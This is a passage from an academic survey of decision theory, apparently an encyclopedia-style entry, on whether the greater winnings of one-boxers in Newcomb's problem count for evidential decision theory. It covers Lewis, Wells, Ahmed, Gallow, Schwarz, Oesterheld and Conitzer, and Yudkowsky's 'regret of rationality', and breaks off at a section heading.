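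Stalnaker (1980) had made a similar point in his letter to Lewis. Someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that she will not find the million, whereas if she had taken only one, she should have bet that she would find it. But this gives her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed only the fair odds and not the contents of the box.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain how a causal theorist can state this reply in terms of which groups people choose to compare. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play, and the Predictor correctly predicts the choices of 900 in each group.

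| Contents of the opaque box | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $1,001,000 |
| Nothing | 100 people get $0 | 900 people get $1,000 |
| Average over both rows | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The opportunity reply points out that two-boxers did better than one-boxers both among people whose box was full and among people whose box was empty. On this view, one-boxers have the higher average only because far more of them had a box with a million dollars in it.

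### Lewis's proof that the dispute is a standoff

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. Perhaps everyone can agree that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a skilled enough Predictor could make irrational people rich. If so, the one-boxers' wealth would prove nothing. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, concluded with regret that one-boxers can consistently reject the moral.

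He showed this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the standard problem, the Predictor pre-rewards one-boxing, which is irrational under CDT. In the variant, it announces that it will pre-reward whichever choice is irrational under EDT. It will leave the million only if it predicts that choice, and if neither choice is irrational under EDT, it will never leave the million. The Predictor is as accurate as before, and the chooser is practically certain of this.

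Under EDT, two-boxing is irrational if P(full | one box) exceeds P(full | two boxes) by more than 0.001, and one-boxing is irrational if the difference is less than 0.001. If the difference is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational.

| Supposed difference | Irrational under EDT | What the Predictor does | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.001 | One-boxing | Leaves the million for one-boxers | About 1 |
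| Exactly 0.001 | Neither | Never leaves the million | About 0 |
| More than 0.001 | Two-boxing | Leaves the million for two-boxers | About −1 |

Each row contradicts itself. In the top row, one-boxing is irrational only if it is no great sign of a million, but the Predictor pays one-boxers because one-boxing is irrational, which makes it an excellent sign of a million. The bottom row fails in the same way with the choices reversed. The middle row requires a difference of exactly 0.001, but if the Predictor never leaves the million, there is no difference. Because 0.001 is so close to zero, this last contradiction requires the chooser to be extremely confident in the Predictor. The new problem is therefore impossible, because convincingly announcing a pre-reward for a choice makes that choice good news, and so rational under EDT.

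Some people who heard the argument thought the new problem was possible after all. They imagined a follower of EDT who thinks, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million for me, and I should take both boxes to get my $1,000." She is certain she won't take only one box, so the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined, and the contradiction in the top row never arises. Lewis replied that a person who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating, so there is nothing left for EDT to rank as rational or irrational. If she is still deliberating, she must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow, so she can't yet be certain that she will do the rational thing.

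Lewis thought that both sides could therefore hold their positions consistently. Under EDT, a chooser can never foresee, when she chooses, that the Predictor has arranged a large reward for the irrational choice and not for the rational one. She could only be surprised by it, whereas two-boxers don't claim to be surprised, since they expect the opaque box to be empty. Under CDT, a chooser can foresee this arrangement and still be right to take both boxes.

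The proof shows that a one-boxer can use the riches argument without anyone being able to turn it against her in the same way. This result is not independent support for EDT, because it holds for any theory that counts an act as rational whenever it would be the best news. It also concerns only what a person expects when making a single choice, and the comparison may differ over a series of choices.

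### Blue eyes and rotten meat

Wells tries to settle the dispute with a case in which everyone should agree that the richer person chose badly. In *Bluecomb* the boxes are the same, but the opaque one holds $1,000,000 if an observer judged beforehand that the chooser has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer but chooses badly, giving up $1,000 every month for no reason.

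Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box in Bluecomb and everyone else tends to take two. Call a theory that favours one-boxing there the insane theory, and a theory that favours two-boxing the sane theory. Followers of the insane theory are richer on average because more of them have blue eyes, not because they get better advice.

Wells thinks the same explanation works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the Predictor scans people's brains for a property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Then Eva is rich because she has E, and people with E usually find a full box. Wells does think a gap in average wealth can show who chose better when everyone has the same opportunities, as in a problem he later builds against EDT, where a fair coin decides what is in the box.

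Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, which shares Lewis's title, makes the same point with a dinner for decision theorists. The host lets guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT. Schwarz also imagines someone who notices that people who fly first class are rich and so decides to buy a first-class ticket.

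A one-boxer can accept all of these verdicts and still deny that the cases are like Newcomb's problem. If Green took only the opaque box, Green would usually find it empty, and Green knows this because people know the colour of their own eyes. Wells himself notes that EDT therefore favours taking both boxes in Bluecomb. The dinner guests likewise know which menu they have before they order. But in Newcomb's problem, nine out of ten people who take only the opaque box find the million, and the chooser knows nothing about herself that makes her an exception.

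Another difference is that eye colour has nothing to do with how someone reasons about boxes, and the two are linked in Bluecomb only by accident. But the Predictor cares about property E only because people who have it tend to make this very choice. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this difference into the principle that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's mere choice.

A two-boxer can reply that neither difference affects what is in the box. Suppose Casey lacks E. Even if she doesn't know this, the opaque box is empty, and taking only that box would leave her with nothing, as it would leave Green. If she knew she lacked E, and the Predictor relied only on E, EDT would favour taking both boxes as well. It is also unclear why it should matter that E is a tendency to one-box. If the dinner host seated guests according to how they tend to order, those with the bad menu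 should still choose the stale bread.

Bluecomb shows that a group whose members choose badly can still end up richer because they have better opportunities, so greater wealth is not enough to show better choosing. Better opportunities could therefore explain the one-boxers' wealth, but Wells needs a further assumption to show that this is the best explanation. He excludes the contents of the box from the assessment of a choice because the agent has no causal control over them. But a one-boxer thinks the close connection between her choice and the contents is enough to give her some of the credit for them.

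### Could a two-boxer have had the million?

The opportunity reply depends on the claim that a two-boxer who left with $1,000 had no opportunity to get more. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks this claim with examples from the debate about free will. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who does something of his own accord, unaware that another man, Black, would have made him do it if Jones had been about to do anything else. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for his act even though he had no alternative. Ahmed needs only the claim that Jones had no alternative, and builds a Newcomb problem from it in stages.

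Jones is voting in the 2008 US presidential election by pressing a button marked M for McCain or O for Obama. He can decide to press M only if a certain brain pattern has occurred a few seconds earlier. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects this pattern. If it appears, Black will immediately make Jones choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama as he always intended. Many philosophers would say that Black's arrangements left Jones with no opportunity to vote for McCain.

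Next, suppose the chip only monitors Jones and Black cannot interfere. Jones then has an opportunity to vote for McCain, because recording what happens in someone's brain doesn't remove any of his opportunities.

In the third case, Black can interfere with the voting machine but not with Jones. If the chip detects the pattern, he reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press M, because nothing interferes with his choice. But he still has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain, because Black has made sure that nobody can press M on a normally working machine.

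Finally, Ahmed replaces the votes with money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this, presses O and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing and pressing O is two-boxing. Jones chooses too late to affect whether the pattern has appeared, and pressing O leaves him $1,000 better off either way.

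By the reasoning of the earlier cases, Jones had an opportunity to press M but no opportunity to press M without getting the million. So he had an opportunity to get the million, and he can't blame his poverty on the lack of one.

The argument shows only that the opportunity reply fails in the last case if Black deprives Jones of the opportunity to vote for McCain in the first. A two-boxer can avoid this conclusion by defining an opportunity as something that would have happened if the person had chosen differently, with the past held fixed. In that sense Jones could not have got the million, because the chip had detected nothing and Black had not paid. But in the same sense he *could* have voted for McCain in the first case, since Black was not actually interfering. It is odd to say this of a man whom Black would never have allowed to vote for McCain, but a causal theorist already reads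 counterfactuals this way and may not mind.

Ahmed then asks whether lacking an opportunity in this sense excuses anyone. He borrows a case from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes and then protests that she couldn't have saved the children. Many people will agree, but they may partly be blaming her for ignoring a suspicion that reaching for both boxes would remove the prize. With a million lives at stake against a stick of gum, even CDT favours one-boxing if she has almost any such suspicion.

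The Frankfurt cases show that the two-boxer's claim to have had no opportunity is not neutral, because it relies on the causal theorist's way of deciding what a person could have done. They do not show that two-boxing is irrational.

### When two people face the same choice

Everyone in the debate agrees that comparing people's winnings is fair only if they faced the same choice. In Gallow's example, Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier round in which both boxes were transparent. They each saw an empty box, while another contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars. Fred took only the box with the million, leaving $1,000 behind, and still ended up far richer than either of them. Erica agrees that he chose badly, but says he faced a different choice from hers because he had different evidence. In the final round, Chloe faced the same choice as Erica, with the same evidence, so Erica thinks it is fair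 to compare their winnings.

Ahmed also thinks that two people face the same choice if they have the same information. Schwarz reports that Ahmed accepts that taking both boxes is best given what is in them, but thinks this is irrelevant because people who attend to such facts consistently end up poorer than people who ignore them. Schwarz thinks that two people face the same choice only if the relevant facts outside their control are also the same. On his view, someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 faces a different choice from someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, even if neither can tell which choice she faces.

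Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT), who choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it is run or modelled, count in a third way, treating even Fred and Erica as facing relevantly the same problem. By that standard, the best choosers are people who would take one box while looking at the million. Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his own standard that would persuade anyone who didn't already share it. He thinks Ahmed and the supporters of FDT are in the same position, and that arguments between decision theories based on who ends up richer always beg the question.

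Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion from a general test of fairness. Under this test, comparing two people's winnings shows how rationally they chose only if their circumstances were the same except for the choice itself and whatever it *made a difference to*. Both sides can accept the test, and it rules out comparing Blue with Green, since neither person's choice makes a difference to eye colour. But they apply it differently to Newcomb's problem. If making a difference means causing something, the comparison is fair only when the box has the same contents for both people, so the riches argument fails. If an act also makes a difference to things it is merely evidence for, the contents can differ and the argument succeeds.

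A one-boxer therefore has to reject the causal account of making a difference before using the argument, and anyone who rejects that account has already rejected CDT. For this reason, Bales thinks the argument settles nothing, and he suspects there may be no neutral way to decide between the theories. His reasoning does not favour two-boxers either, because the opportunity reply depends on the causal account in the same way.

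### Wealth created and wealth held

If two-boxers deny that average wealth measures rationality, they need to explain what does. Chloe is reluctant to say that choosing well is unrelated to getting what one wants. She first tries to equalise opportunities by comparing how each act would do over the long run that a two-boxer can expect, in which the million is there one time in ten. On this comparison, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing.

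Erica objects by describing another game from the show. Contestants choose between a black door and a white door, and a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind whichever door it predicts they will *not* choose. Someone who always picks black averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking white. Someone who always picks white would likewise have done better with black, so both choices fail Chloe's test.

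Chloe then considers choosing between the black and white doors at random, each equally often. If the money is behind each door half the time, she expects to average $50. Erica points out that this holds only if the machine can't predict which door Chloe ends up choosing. If it can, Chloe finds the money one time in five and still averages $20. To give every strategy the same opportunities, Chloe has to assume that people are less predictable than they are.

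So Chloe stops trying to equalise opportunities and instead measures how much a choice adds to a person's wealth compared with the alternative. On average, a two-boxer has $101,000 available and takes all of it, while a one-boxer has $901,000 available and takes $900,000. The one-boxer ends up richer, but her choice has cost her $1,000. Chloe compares her to an heir, whose large fortune doesn't show that he invests wisely.

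Erica suggests measuring how much richer a person is after a choice than before it. By that measure she gained $1,000,000 and Chloe gained $1,000. Chloe answers with a version of the game in which the machine pays the million, if there is one, into the contestant's bank account the day before. Erica would already have the money when she refused the $1,000, so refusing it would add nothing to her fortune. They agree that the timing of the payment makes no relevant difference. Chloe concludes that we should compare what someone ends up with to what she would have had if she had chosen otherwise.

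This measure also solves the problem of the doors. Either choice leaves the contestant $60 worse off on average than the other would have, so neither is worse and both are permissible. But the measure gives a stranger result in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the machine predicted that the contestant would take Y, and nothing otherwise. The machine is right nine times in ten.

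| Choice | Average winnings | What the other envelope would have paid | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe thinks X is the rational choice because it wastes less, even though people who choose Y take home twice as much. Erica finds this absurd and asks again why Chloe isn't rich. Chloe replies that she cares how much wealth her choices create, not how much she happened to be given.

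Erica still thinks she deserves credit for the million in Newcomb's problem, because leaving the $1,000 behind was strong evidence that the million was there. She has little reason to adopt Chloe's measure, which relies on what a person would have had with the contents of the box held fixed, just as Erica's relies on conditional probabilities. Gallow's proposal connects rationality with success for two-boxers, but they have to accept that a rational person may knowingly choose the envelope that pays half as much on average.

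## Problems that make evidential or causal choosers poorer

Followers of EDT leave Newcomb's problem richer than followers of CDT, but they don't come out ahead in every other problem. If they did, the two-boxer's explanations would start to look like excuses. Philosophers have devised some problems that make evidential choosers poorer, and others in which causal choosers hand over money they could have kept.

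### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the chooser can see into both boxes before she decides. The Predictor still leaves the million only for people it expects to take one box. Gibbard and Harper imagined a million people playing this version. One per cent of them found the million, and only one per cent of those also took the $1,000.

When both boxes are transparent, EDT favours taking both, as CDT does. The chooser can already see whether the million is there, so her choice is no longer evidence about it, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way. A good Predictor will expect her to reason this way, so she will usually find the million missing and leave with $1,000, as a follower of CDT would. The people who get rich are those who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million, as FDT recommends.

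Those people could ask the evidential theorist why she isn't rich. According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that a theory should be judged only by outcomes its followers could foresee from the evidence they had when they chose. Someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting a million, whatever she does. Schwarz objects that this way of testing theories already assumes EDT.

EDT also doesn't capture every one-boxer's reasoning. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, recalls that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They thought committing to one box makes the million likely to be there.

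### Paying not to look

In Wells's *Viewcomb*, the chooser can look inside the opaque box for free before deciding, or pay a fee to decide without looking. A follower of CDT looks, and takes both boxes whatever she sees.

A follower of EDT knows that she too would take both boxes after looking, and at 90 per cent accuracy people who take both average $101,000. If she pays the fee, she won't know what is in the opaque box, so she will take only that box and can expect $900,000 minus the fee. Wells calculates that she would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid free information. This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the cost is negligible.

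Her behaviour is strange, but with a fee of $1,000 she still averages $899,000, far more than the causal chooser. Someone who looked and took only one box whatever she saw would do better still, even though she would give up $1,000 for nothing if the box was empty. Wells therefore doesn't treat Viewcomb as a riches argument against EDT.

Elga's play shows how avoiding evidence looks to a bystander. As Professor Evidentia prepares to fire the stun gun, the donor tries to tell her whether last week's 20 shocks happened, but she sticks her fingers in her ears. Either answer would convince her that another shock could only add pain, so she wouldn't fire. By her reasoning, not firing would be bad news about last week.

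An administrator then says that the device scanned the donor by mistake, so the donor must decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that a rational and kind donor would fire, but she remembers her own week and hopes the donor won't. Causal theorists have to explain Professor Causey's sore fingers. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory need good arguments for its verdict and also an explanation of why the opposite verdict is so tempting.

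### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells wanted a case in which evidential choosers end up poorer than causal choosers even though everyone has the same opportunities. In *Newcomb Coin Toss*, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, which the chooser must pay. She can take the box free or buy it for $3,000, which gets her nothing extra. On average, people who take the box free gain $1,000 and people who buy it lose $2,000.

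After the coin has settled the contents, the Predictor forecasts whether the chooser will buy. It then turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and it expects her to take the box free, or off if the box holds the invoice and it expects her to buy. In the other two cases, it tosses a coin to set the light. The chooser may look at the light before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

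Suppose for simplicity that the Predictor never errs. If it expects someone to buy, the light is on only when the box holds the cheque, so a buyer who sees it on is certain to get the cheque. The light is off for a buyer in all the invoice cases and half the cheque cases, so if she sees it off, she has a one in three chance of the cheque. For someone who takes the box for free, the chance is two in three if the light is on and zero if it is off. These chances give the following evidential values.

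| What the chooser knows | Value of buying | Value of taking it free |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| The light is off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She has not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Eva, who follows EDT, would buy the box whatever the light showed. She can work this out before looking, when buying still seems a bad idea. So she pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Casey, who follows CDT, sees that taking the box for free leaves her $3,000 better off whatever the light shows. She doesn't pay the fee, and gains $1,000 on average. In Wells's version, the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and Eva and Casey make the same choices.

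Wells argues that Eva can't blame her smaller winnings on her opportunities, and offers causal theorists a taunt of their own, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" A fair coin settles the contents before the Predictor arrives, and the Predictor controls only the light, so Eva finds the cheque as often as Casey does. Eva envies Casey's decisions here, whereas in Newcomb's problem Casey envied the contents of Eva's box.

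One defence of Eva is that she loses only because she can't bind herself to a later choice. If she could commit to taking the box free, she would skip the fee and do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability doesn't explain why only Eva loses money.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He identifies four problems that the example could describe and argues that evidential choosers do at least as well as causal choosers in each, though the evidential choosers typically have better opportunities. He adds a different case in which causal choosers have the same opportunities as evidential choosers but end up poorer.

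An evidential theorist can use the figures above to resist the charge that buying makes people poorer. Buyers do better than people who take the box free, both among those who see the light on and among those who see it off. Buyers do worse overall because they find the light off three times in four, while the others find it off one time in four. If people face the same choice only when they have the same information, then buyers never do worse in a fair comparison made after they have looked.

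Weatherson reports Ahmed's answer about the fee: Eva and Casey have different information even at the start, because Eva knows she will follow EDT later and Casey knows she will follow CDT. A causal chooser who expected to convert to EDT before seeing the light would pay the fee too. Weatherson replies that choosers in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs, since the two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty and the one-boxer thinks it is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original riches argument fails as well.

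An evidential theorist might say that those beliefs differ only because of the choice the two people are now making, whereas Eva's belief concerns a choice she has yet to make. But she expects to buy only because she follows EDT, so it is hard to excuse the loss the theory causes just because its followers can foresee it.

### Bets on baseball

In 2008, Frank Arntzenius tried to build a case against evidential decision theory (EDT). In his example, the Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox, and Mary must bet on one team before each game.

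| Mary's bet | If it wins | If it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Yankees | gains $1 | loses $2 |
| Red Sox | gains $2 | loses $1 |

Just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she hears that she will win, betting on the Red Sox gains her $2 and betting on the Yankees gains her $1. If she hears that she will lose, betting on the Red Sox loses her $1 and betting on the Yankees loses her $2. EDT therefore favours the Red Sox every time, but they win only one game in ten, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game. Always betting on the Yankees would gain her an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius held that CDT recommends this, because Mary's bet has no effect on who wins and she can't work out from the news about her bet alone which team will win.

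Ahmed and Price answered that the argument confuses two states of information. Before the predictor speaks, Mary expects the Red Sox to be the worse bet, and EDT doesn't yet favour them. After it speaks, EDT favours them, and she rightly expects to do better by backing them. Among people told that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among people told that they will lose, Red Sox backers again do a dollar better. As with the light, the group that does better on each piece of news does worse overall because it gets the bad news more often.

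Wells accepts this answer and adds that CDT favours the Yankees only if Mary's credence that they will win is above two-thirds. If she has heard that her bet will lose and is about to back the Yankees, she should expect the Yankees to lose, so the Red Sox look better. If she then switches, she should expect the Red Sox to lose, and the Yankees look better again. Arntzenius avoided this by assuming that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make.

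Wells also considered letting Mary pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. Followers of either theory would pay and then bet on the Yankees, so neither group would end up richer than the other.

### A game of signals

Weatherson describes a case in which the choosers decide differently despite having the same beliefs. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees the result. The Predictor has already forecast what she would announce after each result. She announces "up" or "down", and the Predictor guesses how the coin landed. It tries to guess correctly, and tosses its own coin if her announcement is uninformative or unexpected. The chooser's payoffs, in points, are as follows.

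| Result and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any theory favours "up". After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says "down", the Predictor has almost certainly expected it and will know that the coin landed tails, which gives her 44 points. She reasons that if she says "up" after both results, her announcement reveals nothing, so the Predictor guesses at random and she averages 34 after tails. She therefore says "down". But because she says "up" only after heads, "up" reveals heads, and she never gets the 400. She gets 40 points after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

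Gallow defends a version of CDT that favours saying "up" after tails. If the Predictor expected "up", saying "up" scores 12 points more than saying "down" (34 against 22). If it expected "down", saying "up" scores only 4 points less (40 against 44). Followers of Gallow's theory therefore always say "up", the Predictor can only guess, and they average 127 points.

Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow is right. If the prize of 400 were below 60, evidential choosers would end up richer, and neither theory's advice would change. The theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when that prize can no longer be won, so which theory's followers end up richer depends on a prize that is irrelevant to the disputed decision. Other versions of CDT agree with EDT in this game. Causal theorists all take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree about problems in which no option is better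 in every state.

### Selling boxes to causal theorists

That disagreement matters for a case against CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing the money, so on average he loses a quarter of a dollar:

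0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT he should keep his dollar. Under CDT he should ask how likely each box is to be full, without treating his own choice as evidence. The seller never expects him to buy both boxes, so at least one is full. His credences that each is full must therefore add up to at least 1, which means that one of them is at least 0.5. Buying that box has a causal value of at least

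0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The opportunity reply is less help here, because this buyer could always have walked away without losing anything.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes. He predicts his Tuesday choice as he would any other event, expects it to cost him 25 cents, and pays the 20 cents. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Like Eva, he pays to avoid a decision that he expects to make and already dislikes.

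The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which matters because a causal theorist might deny that anyone could predict him well. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3, and he will still buy at an average loss. People are seldom perfectly unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost against human opponents. They add that a seller could perfectly predict a deterministic computer program if she knew its source code.

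Tossing a coin to choose a box would protect the buyer from an ordinary seller, since the buyer would find the money half the time. The usual form of CDT permits a coin toss when the boxes look equally good but doesn't require one. A seller who could see the buyer toss the coin could empty the boxes in response, so the toss would cause the buyer to lose.

Another reply is that people often have good reason to disagree with their later selves. A causal chooser would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the Predictor examines her, but would take both boxes afterwards. An evidential chooser faced with transparent boxes would pay to make the same commitment before looking, but would take both after seeing the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in those cases the chooser loses her influence over the contents or learns what they are, while nothing comparable happens between Monday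 and Tuesday.

The more promising reply is to change the theory. The buyer might use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable set he takes seriously. The left box is probably empty on one such set and the right box on another, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both dominates whatever the probabilities are. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the sale as a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they acknowledge that this modification escapes it. Dominance doesn't favour buying either box, so the example is a more direct objection to the standard causal formula than to two-boxing.

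### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed attacks the dominance argument for two-boxing, which relies on the principle that nobody should choose an option if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. He argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates it for sequences.

In *Newcomb insurance*, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the Predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* sets out the combined payoffs.

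| Choices | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal chooser who trusts the Predictor will bet that it was right. Knowing this in advance, she may take either one box or two, depending on what she thinks it predicted. Either way, reversing both her choice of boxes and her bet would have paid $50 more, whatever the prediction was. A follower of EDT also forgoes that $50, since she takes one box and bets that the Predictor was right, but she never accepted the principle.

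Schwarz replies that the principle was plausible only for things a person can control at one time. When a chooser picks her boxes, she can't also place her later bet, so she should treat that bet like another person's act. Likewise, neither player in a prisoner's dilemma can bring about mutual cooperation alone. Schwarz admits that his preferred version of CDT may rule out a plan as a whole but permit each of its steps. This is a weakness, because nothing relevant seems to change between the steps.

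Neal doubts that anyone could set up Newcomb insurance without fantastic technology, and thinks that causal theorists can resolve the resulting indecision sensibly.

In Ahmed's companion case, *Psycho Insurance*, pressing a button costs the chooser $1 if the Predictor expected her to press it and wins her $1 if the Predictor didn't. She may then bet that the forecast was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses 50 cents whatever the forecast was. According to Ahmed, CDT leads her to do both if she thinks it more likely than not that the Predictor expected her to press.

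Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that she should lose this suspicion as she deliberates. If she decides not to press, she will become confident that the Predictor expected that, and she can expect to win the 50 cents. Deciding to press can also seem stable to her, since she would then expect to lose more by not pressing. Schwarz therefore favours a version of CDT that selects the best of the stable decisions, though more permissive versions may still allow the loss.

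### Comparing the results

The table compares the average results. They are for 90 per cent accuracy and a $1,000 fee in Viewcomb, and for a nearly perfect Predictor in Newcomb insurance.

| Problem | Followers of EDT | Followers of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Viewcomb | $899,000 | $101,000 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
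| Baseball bets | −$0.70 | $0.70, on Arntzenius's assumption |
| Signals game | 42 points | 127 points, on Gallow's version |
| Sale of two boxes | $0 | −$0.25 |
| Newcomb insurance | about $125 | about $125 or $25 |

Neither theory's followers do best in every problem, and counting the problems in which each group does better would be pointless, because anyone can add more. Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories, there is a problem in which followers of the first do better on average and another in which followers of the second do. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that followers of any theory do worse in a problem that pays people simply for following a different one.

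Each side therefore has to say which problems count. Causal theorists discount Newcomb's problem and Viewcomb because evidential choosers had more money available to them. Evidential theorists discount the coin toss and the baseball bets because the people compared had different information. Each side's standard favours its own theory, as in Newcomb's problem, so comparing wealth doesn't show which theory is better.

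Weatherson extends his objection to the riches argument beyond EDT. He suspects that nobody who judges each choice only by what could still follow from it can coherently use the argument. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT, which leave $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent, can use it.

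## Regret of rationality: envying another person's choice

Someone who takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 may well wish she were more like the people who left with $1 million. Causal theorists usually accept this but deny that it is an objection to her choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence, thinks it is a serious objection. In his view, a person who envies somebody merely for choosing differently has misunderstood what rationality requires.

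### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce gave the causal theorist's answer in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In his version, a psychologist has already put $1,000,000 into the bank accounts of people he expects to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and has the million, while Rachel, a committed causal theorist, takes the $1,000 and has only that.

When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel says that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew this about herself and knew that the psychologist knew it, so she had good reason to think the million was not in her account. The $1,000 was the most she could get, whatever she did.

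Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel can and should say yes, because the psychologist would then have paid her. Irene takes this as an admission that taking the money wasn't so smart. Joyce replies that this doesn't follow, because Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel's were nothing and $1,000. Rachel still thinks both of them should take the extra $1,000.

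An evidential theorist who already knew that the account was empty would take the $1,000 too, so Rachel's appeal to self-knowledge does not by itself justify two-boxing in the standard problem. For that, she needs her other claim, based on dominance, that people should take the $1,000 whatever type they are.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, quotes this dialogue and rejects Rachel's answer. His essay is informal, and he says it isn't a knockdown criticism of CDT, but one can set out its main argument in steps:

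1. A rational agent should win, meaning that she should get as much as she can of whatever she values.
2. The Predictor responds only to the choice it predicts, and not to the reasoning behind that choice.
3. People can make either choice, however they reason.
4. So when Rachel envies Irene, she envies only Irene's choice.
5. A rational person never envies someone else's mere choice.
6. CDT leaves its followers with this envy, so it is wrong about what is rational.

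Winning need not be selfish, since someone who cares about other people's happiness wins by making them happy. Yudkowsky thinks that people who believe the reasonable choice sometimes predictably loses have the wrong idea of reason. He treats causal theorists such as Joyce separately, because they think two-boxers are doing their best to win, and he needs the rest of his argument to answer them.

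A causal theorist might object that taking one box would require her to believe, absurdly, that her choice affects what is inside. Yudkowsky answers that she can take one box without believing this. That is true, but it doesn't give her a reason to do so.

Yudkowsky would first find out which people leave with the most money and then work out from them what is reasonable, rather than deciding what is reasonable and then checking whether reasonable people get rich. This is the riches argument again, with the same dispute about whether the people compared faced the same choice. The envy principle is new in that it appeals to Rachel's own wishes rather than to an outsider's comparison. Yudkowsky advises her to do the act she envies.

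### What higher stakes add

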